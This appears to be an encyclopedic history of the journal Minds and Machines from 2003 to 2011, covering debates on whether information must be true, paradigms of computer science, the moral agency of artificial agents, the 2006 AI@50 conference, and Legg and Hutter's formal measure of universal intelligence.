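In November 2003 Luciano Floridi introduced an issue on the philosophy of information, which studies what information is and recasts philosophical problems in terms of it. According to dblp, the issue included papers on logic, perception and whether logical truths carry any information. The subject continued in the next issue, where five of the seven papers have "information" in their titles.

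In May 2004, the journal published an argument over whether information, in the sense of what a message tells someone, has to be true. Floridi held that it does, and Fetzer, the journal's founder, disagreed in "Information: Does it Have To Be True?" According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 14*, this was the first of two short papers by Fetzer that came directly after Floridi's 25-page outline of what he called a theory of strongly semantic information.

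Suppose a timetable gives 9.15 as the departure time of a train that leaves at 9.05. On Floridi's view, the timetable contains misinformation about when the train leaves, and misinformation is not a kind of information, just as a forged banknote is not a kind of money. On Fetzer's view, the timetable contains false information.

One reason to side with Floridi is the connection between information and knowledge. People consult a timetable to find out when the train leaves, and someone who reads the wrong time, 9.15, has not found out. Another reason concerns how to measure information. A natural measure is how many possibilities a statement rules out, so "it will rain on Tuesday" carries more information than "it will rain this week". But on this measure a self-contradictory statement would be the most informative of all, because it rules out every possibility. Requiring information to be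 true excludes contradictions. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because the milder requirement that information be consistent would exclude them too.

Ordinary usage supports Fetzer. The title of his second paper, "Disinformation: The Use of False Information", would be a contradiction if Floridi were right, yet few readers would find it odd. Computers also handle false data in the same way as true data, such as an out-of-date address in a database. A programmer who had to check that every entry was true before calling it information could hardly use the word.

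The disagreement is partly about words, since each side can describe the timetable well. But it also affects what a theory of information can be used for. A theory of how people come to know things from messages has to include truth somewhere, and Floridi put it in the definition of information, but a theory of what machines store and transmit does not need it. The journal's readers included people with both interests, which helps explain why the question was discussed there.

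### What kind of subject is computer science?

Three more special issues appeared before the journal turned to computer science itself. In the November 2004 issue, Kevin Korb presented machine learning as a kind of philosophy of science, because programs that draw general rules from data face some of the same problems as scientists. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 16* lists the other two, both from 2006. Jon Dorbolo's February issue was about Daniel Dennett and included an interview with him. Rolf Haenni and Stephan Hartmann's August issue collected papers on causality, uncertainty and ignorance.

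Raymond Turner and Amnon Eden edited the July 2007 issue on the philosophy of computer science. Its longest paper, according to dblp's listing for volume 17, is Eden's "Three Paradigms of Computer Science". A paradigm here is a set of shared assumptions about what a subject is and how to work in it. Eden distinguished people who treat computer science as a branch of mathematics from those who treat it as engineering and those who treat it as a natural science.

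A program that sorts lists of names shows why this matters. A mathematician would treat the program as an abstract object and establish that it works by proving that it will sort any list. An engineer would treat it as a product and try it on many lists until it seemed reliable enough. Someone who saw computer science as a natural science would investigate the running program by forming hypotheses about its behaviour and testing them by experiment. This last approach is a sensible way to study a program that has learned from data and whose behaviour its builders can't predict, though it may seem excessive for sorting names.

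Each approach has a weakness that another makes up for. A proof covers every possible list, but only for the program as written, so it can't show that the chip will work properly or that the customer wanted the names in that order. The old dispute over proving programs correct, in which Fetzer had taken part, was about this sort of gap. Tests run on the actual machine but cover only the cases somebody tries, and even a program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. Experiments can support general claims about behaviour, though a later experiment may overturn them.

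The argument between Davis and Ord shows the same division. Davis pointed out that no amount of watching the output could certify a hypercomputer, which is an objection about testing. Ord replied that people trust ordinary computers partly because they can follow the steps, which is closer to the mathematician's reason.

The 2007 issue also dealt directly with hypercomputation. Davis had relied on Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, who proved that any machine satisfying four idealised physical principles can do no more than some Turing machine. In *Physical Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir asked how many of the physically possible computing machines those principles cover. Their question is central to Davis's first argument, because Gandy's theorem shifts the burden of proof onto defenders of hypercomputation only if his principles hold for every machine that physics allows.

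### Scientific philosophy

The last special issues of Moor's editorship moved further into the sciences. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 18* lists one from December 2008 by Philippe Huneman and Paul Humphreys on emergence, in which a whole system has properties that its parts lack, and how computation bears on it. Colin Schmidt edited "Computation and the Natural World" in November 2009, according to the journal's *Volumes and issues*. A year later Tony Veale, Pablo Gervás and Rafael Pérez y Pérez introduced a set of papers on computational creativity. According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 20*, these covered programs that arrange furniture, plan stories and construct ironic similes.

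In his editorial of February 2011, Gregory Wheeler presented his plans for the journal as a change of direction. He wrote that philosophers of artificial intelligence had previously been occupied with whether the idea made sense and with the ethics of possible future technologies, but that many were now full members of the research community. He wanted the journal to publish "scientific philosophy", which would draw closely on the sciences of mind and computation and aim to advance them rather than offer detached commentary. He also promised to continue the journal's tradition of critical discussion.

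The journal had already published work on the subjects Wheeler named. He mentioned machine learning and probabilistic models of causes, which Korb's issue had covered in 2004 and Haenni and Hartmann's in 2006. Korb also co-wrote a paper in the 2006 issue, and Jon Williamson wrote for both. Wheeler also singled out heuristics and rational decision-making, and the 2006 issue has a paper on how causal knowledge simplifies decisions. Such work appeared outside the guest-edited issues too. In June 2008 an ordinary issue carried a technical paper by Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes on drawing reliable conclusions about causes from data.

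Wheeler did give this work a higher rank, by making it the journal's stated aim. Under Moor it had appeared alongside work on accelerating machines and the definition of information, and an interview with Dennett, and no known editorial from those years put one kind of philosophy ahead of the others. Wheeler's first volume did not look very different, however. It included special issues on the philosophy of computer science, which Turner and Eden had covered four years earlier, and on how people construct personal identities online. Special issues take a long time to prepare, so at least the first of these may have begun under Moor.

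## Artificial intelligence and machine ethics, 2004 to 2010

Under Moor, *Minds and Machines* published much of its work on artificial intelligence in regular issues. There is no record of which of these papers he chose himself, but several came from a conference he directed in 2006. The journal had started publishing papers on the ethics of artificial agents in 2004.

### Moral agents without minds

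In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, from the August 2004 issue, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders propose a "mind-less morality". Philosophers who ask whether a machine could act morally usually start with whether it has thoughts, feelings or free will, but Floridi and Sanders set those questions aside, much as Turing had set aside the question of whether machines think. Their approach relies on levels of abstraction, where a level is the set of observable features someone chooses for describing a system.

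Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent at a given level of abstraction if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus, an autonomous one can also change state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. For example, a hospital pump might raise a patient's dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button, lower it overnight by itself, and learn from the patient's history how strongly to respond to the button. A nurse who sees only button presses and doses would find all three features. The engineer who wrote the software also sees the learning procedure, which is a fixed set of rules, so at the engineer's level the pump is not adaptable and not an agent.

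Morality then works as a threshold on the observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is a maximum safe dose, a pump that exceeds it once is evil. The pump can be morally accountable, as the source of a wrong that people should correct by repairing it or switching it off, without being responsible in the sense of deserving blame.

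This approach also covers animals and organisations, and people already hold companies to account without asking whether they have minds. But the moral judgement depends mostly on the threshold, which somebody has to choose. A pump with a badly chosen maximum could kill patients and still count as morally good.

In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) used levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They separated the user's view from the designer's, and imagined a table that controls what the agent does. If the agent can't modify its table, the designer can see how the agent differs from a human being. They concluded that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argued that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, and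 so can learn and form something like intentions.

Floridi and Sanders could accept the point about responsibility, since they never said that software had to be responsible. A hospital can withdraw a faulty pump and still sue its maker. The disagreement is over whether the designer's view should settle what counts as an agent. The designer is often best placed to prevent harm, which is a reason to hold the designer responsible, but the nurse's description of the pump could still be correct.

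Six months before Floridi and Sanders's paper, Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* had replied to an earlier version of their view. Stahl defined information as data with meaning, and argued that computers process only the data. He tested the idea on the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. In that test, a questioner discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the questioner does no better than chance at identifying it.

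Stahl granted that computers could add up benefits and harms quickly and apply a rule without favouritism. To show what they lack, he gave the example of somebody who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. The person might have been saving her from a reckless skater, doing what she asked, trying to get her killed by a lorry, or reacting to a bird that startled him. The list of possibly relevant facts is endless, and Stahl held that no algorithm can settle in advance which ones matter. People learn to judge this by growing up among others who argue about such cases. He thought a machine might one day learn in a similar way if it had a body and emotions.

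Stahl also admitted that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one. He was right that this would not happen soon, but the language model that did so well in the 2025 tests had learned largely from text, without the body or emotions that he thought necessary. But he had also argued that passing would show that a machine can talk convincingly about morality, which is little evidence of how it will act.

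Stahl thought there might be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents, whereas Floridi and Sanders thought a computer could be a moral agent without being responsible.

### AI@50

Moor's conference, AI@50, took place at Dartmouth from 13 to 15 July 2006. It marked fifty years since the Dartmouth Summer Research Project, the 1956 meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. It also aimed to assess the field's progress and discuss where it was going or should go. Dartmouth's dean of faculty and provost provided the initial funding. Two foundations contributed more, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, granted $200,000. According to the conference programme (Dartmouth College, 2006), DARPA's support paid for 25 young researchers to attend.

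Five participants from 1956 came back: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Trenchard More, Oliver Selfridge and Ray Solomonoff. In The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), Moor said the idea was to "kind of pass the torch". Solomonoff told the paper he wasn't ready to stop working.

In his report on the conference, Moor described a field without a shared theory. McCarthy still preferred to build artificial intelligence on logic, while David Mumford argued that probabilistic methods were displacing logic. Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". Peter Norvig gave the example of a program that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. Moor thought these disagreements could be a sign of health, since nobody knew which approach would succeed.

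The report also records what the five veterans expected by 2056. McCarthy thought human-level artificial intelligence was likely but not assured. Selfridge expected machines to plan and to have something like feelings, but not to reach the human level, and More doubted that they would ever match human imagination. Solomonoff thought that really smart machines were not far off and that the danger was political, because they would give individuals and governments so much power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many attendees disagreed. By late 2026, AI systems had passed the test in five-minute conversations, were solving famous open problems in mathematics, and often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Solomonoff's and Kurzweil's predictions therefore look more accurate than Selfridge's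 or More's.

Moor was cautious. He noted that Herbert Simon had predicted a computer would become chess champion within ten years, and that it took about forty.

### From the conference to the journal

The last afternoon of AI@50 consisted of seven "selected submitted papers". A comparison with dblp shows that six of them have counterparts by the same people in the journal's 2007 volume, in the regular March and October issues. One speaker changed his title from "Did You Leave That 'Contraption' Alone With Your Little Sister?" to "Children, Robots and... the Parental Role".

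This is the clearest link between Moor's conferences and the journal after the Turing test papers of 2000 and 2001, but nobody recorded who selected the submissions. The Turing test papers are easier to trace to him. Floridi and Sanders's reference list names "Moore, J.H." as editor of the February 2001 issue, which suggests that Moor put it together as well as the one before it, but there is no similar credit for 2007.

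Two of the six papers were about machine ethics, the study of how machines might act on or reason about moral principles. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, reported on a 2005 symposium that brought their disciplines together. One speaker had a machine test its rules as Kant recommended, by checking whether everyone could follow them. Another team proposed formal proofs that a robot would take only permissible actions, and a third wanted to gather ordinary people's moral opinions from the web. The report also drew on an early version of Moor's division of machines into ethical-impact, implicit, explicit and full ethical agents, which he published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006.

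The Andersons thought that a machine might need free will before anyone could blame it, but not to do the right thing. It should, though, be able to justify its actions by citing a principle. Marcello Guarini, who also presented at the symposium, built a neural network that shows why this is difficult. As Wallach (2007) described in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained the network on 22 short cases about two people called Jack and Jill, in which, for example, killing that saved innocent lives was permissible and killing for money was not. The network then sorted another 38 cases fairly well. But it was sensitive to its training, and could treat men and women differently unless Jack and Jill had done exactly the same things in the original cases. It also could not give reasons for its verdicts, an ability Guarini considered essential for a more complete artificial moral agent.

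Guarini's paper in the 2007 volume objected to the philosopher Paul Thagard's view that people reason morally by making their beliefs, goals and actions fit together as well as possible. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) recalled his main objection, which was that nobody can consciously calculate how well everything fits without some aid, and that leaving the calculation to an aid or to the unconscious misses much of what matters in reflective reasoning.

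In 2010 the journal published Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which used neural networks to argue against Jonathan Dancy. Dancy holds that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, and had suggested that neural networks could show how people make moral judgements without them. Guarini later examined a network of this kind and found that features of a case made their own contributions to how it was classified. He had trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible. It classified a killing that represented an abortion after rape as impermissible, but its internal representation of that case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Escaping nine months in bed had counted in favour of other actions and still did here, although the killing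 outweighed it. That looks much like a principle, even if it isn't explicitly stated in the network. It may also explain how an analogy can change a person's mind about a case like this one.

The other papers from the conference had less to do with ethics. J. Storrs Hall wrote about artificial intelligence that improves itself, one of the topics proposed for the 1956 meeting. Optimists expected a feedback loop in which a better program writes a still better one. Sceptics called this the bootstrap fallacy and could point to half a century of failed attempts. The outcome depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one harder. A program that gets 10 per cent better every month will be about three times as good after a year, but if each month's gain is half the previous one, it will never be much more than 20 per cent better. Vincent Müller examined Rodney Brooks's proposal to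 build robots without internal representations of the world. He found that conventional systems already had most of its supposedly new features, and that what remained was the rejection of central control. Eric Steinhart imagined "digital ghosts", programs that would hold complete information about a dead person's life and reproduce that person's beliefs and desires.

### A formula for intelligence

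The December 2007 issue included *Universal Intelligence*, a 54-page paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that was not on the AI@50 programme. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, without a human judge or a comparison with people. Informally, they defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It then sees the coins and receives a dollar if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. For the formal measure, Legg and Hutter required that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. The score of an agent π is then

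Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer can simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 2 and weight 1/4, the other with K = 5 and weight 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. An agent that earns 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.153. The second agent has the higher average reward, but the first scores higher because it does better in the simple environment, which has more weight.

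Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Their measure also ranks some simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment. A basic program that remembers which actions brought rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weighted by simplicity, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

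No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and by the halting problem there is no general way to tell whether those programs will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accepted this but replied that they were offering a definition, which practical tests could approximate. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence, since statisticians can test a sequence for many patterns but not for every possible one.

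The choice of computer causes more trouble, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter called the reference machine. They pointed out that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a few bits can change the scores a lot. If another machine gave the two environments in the example K = 5 and K = 2 instead, the first agent would score about 0.053 and the second about 0.241, which would reverse their ranking. Bill Hibbard pressed this objection, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states its most general form, that for any agent and any single environment, some reference machine makes the agent's score almost exactly equal to its reward in that environment.

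*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gave a partial answer by turning the definition into a practical test that sampled programs at random from a simple reference machine. The results changed little after minor modifications to the machine. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one basic design and can't show which machine is right.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the measure is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those with a K of 100 or less determine almost the whole score. Legg and Hutter wanted simplicity to count, but a measure of general intelligence that gives most environments almost no weight is hard to accept without a better reason for the exact weights. The measure also gives no weight to environments that a Turing machine can't simulate, which would matter if the defenders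 of hypercomputation were right about the physical world.

### Decisions about values

Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't choose its goals, since the environment determines what brings a reward. Moor's 1979 paper favoured letting computers decide wherever they did it better than people, except that they should never choose human values and goals. The exception fits the rest of his argument well, because people use their values and goals to judge whether a computer decides better than a person, and a computer that chose the standard for judging its own decisions could hardly fail to meet it.

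In *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, one of the journal's 2025 memorial papers, Herman Tavani argued that Moor's work on privacy deserved much more attention than it had received.

Deborah Johnson (2025) was more critical. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argued that people can't keep the choice of values away from computers, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. For example, a hospital might tell a program that ranks patients for transplants to save as many years of life as possible, and believe that it had settled the question of values. But the program still has to weigh a good chance of five more years against a small chance of twenty, and perhaps a patient who has waited for years against one who is sicker. Moor could reply that people should have the final say and can correct rankings they dislike. But they would have to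 notice how the program weighs patients, and if it learned from past decisions, nobody may have chosen those weights.
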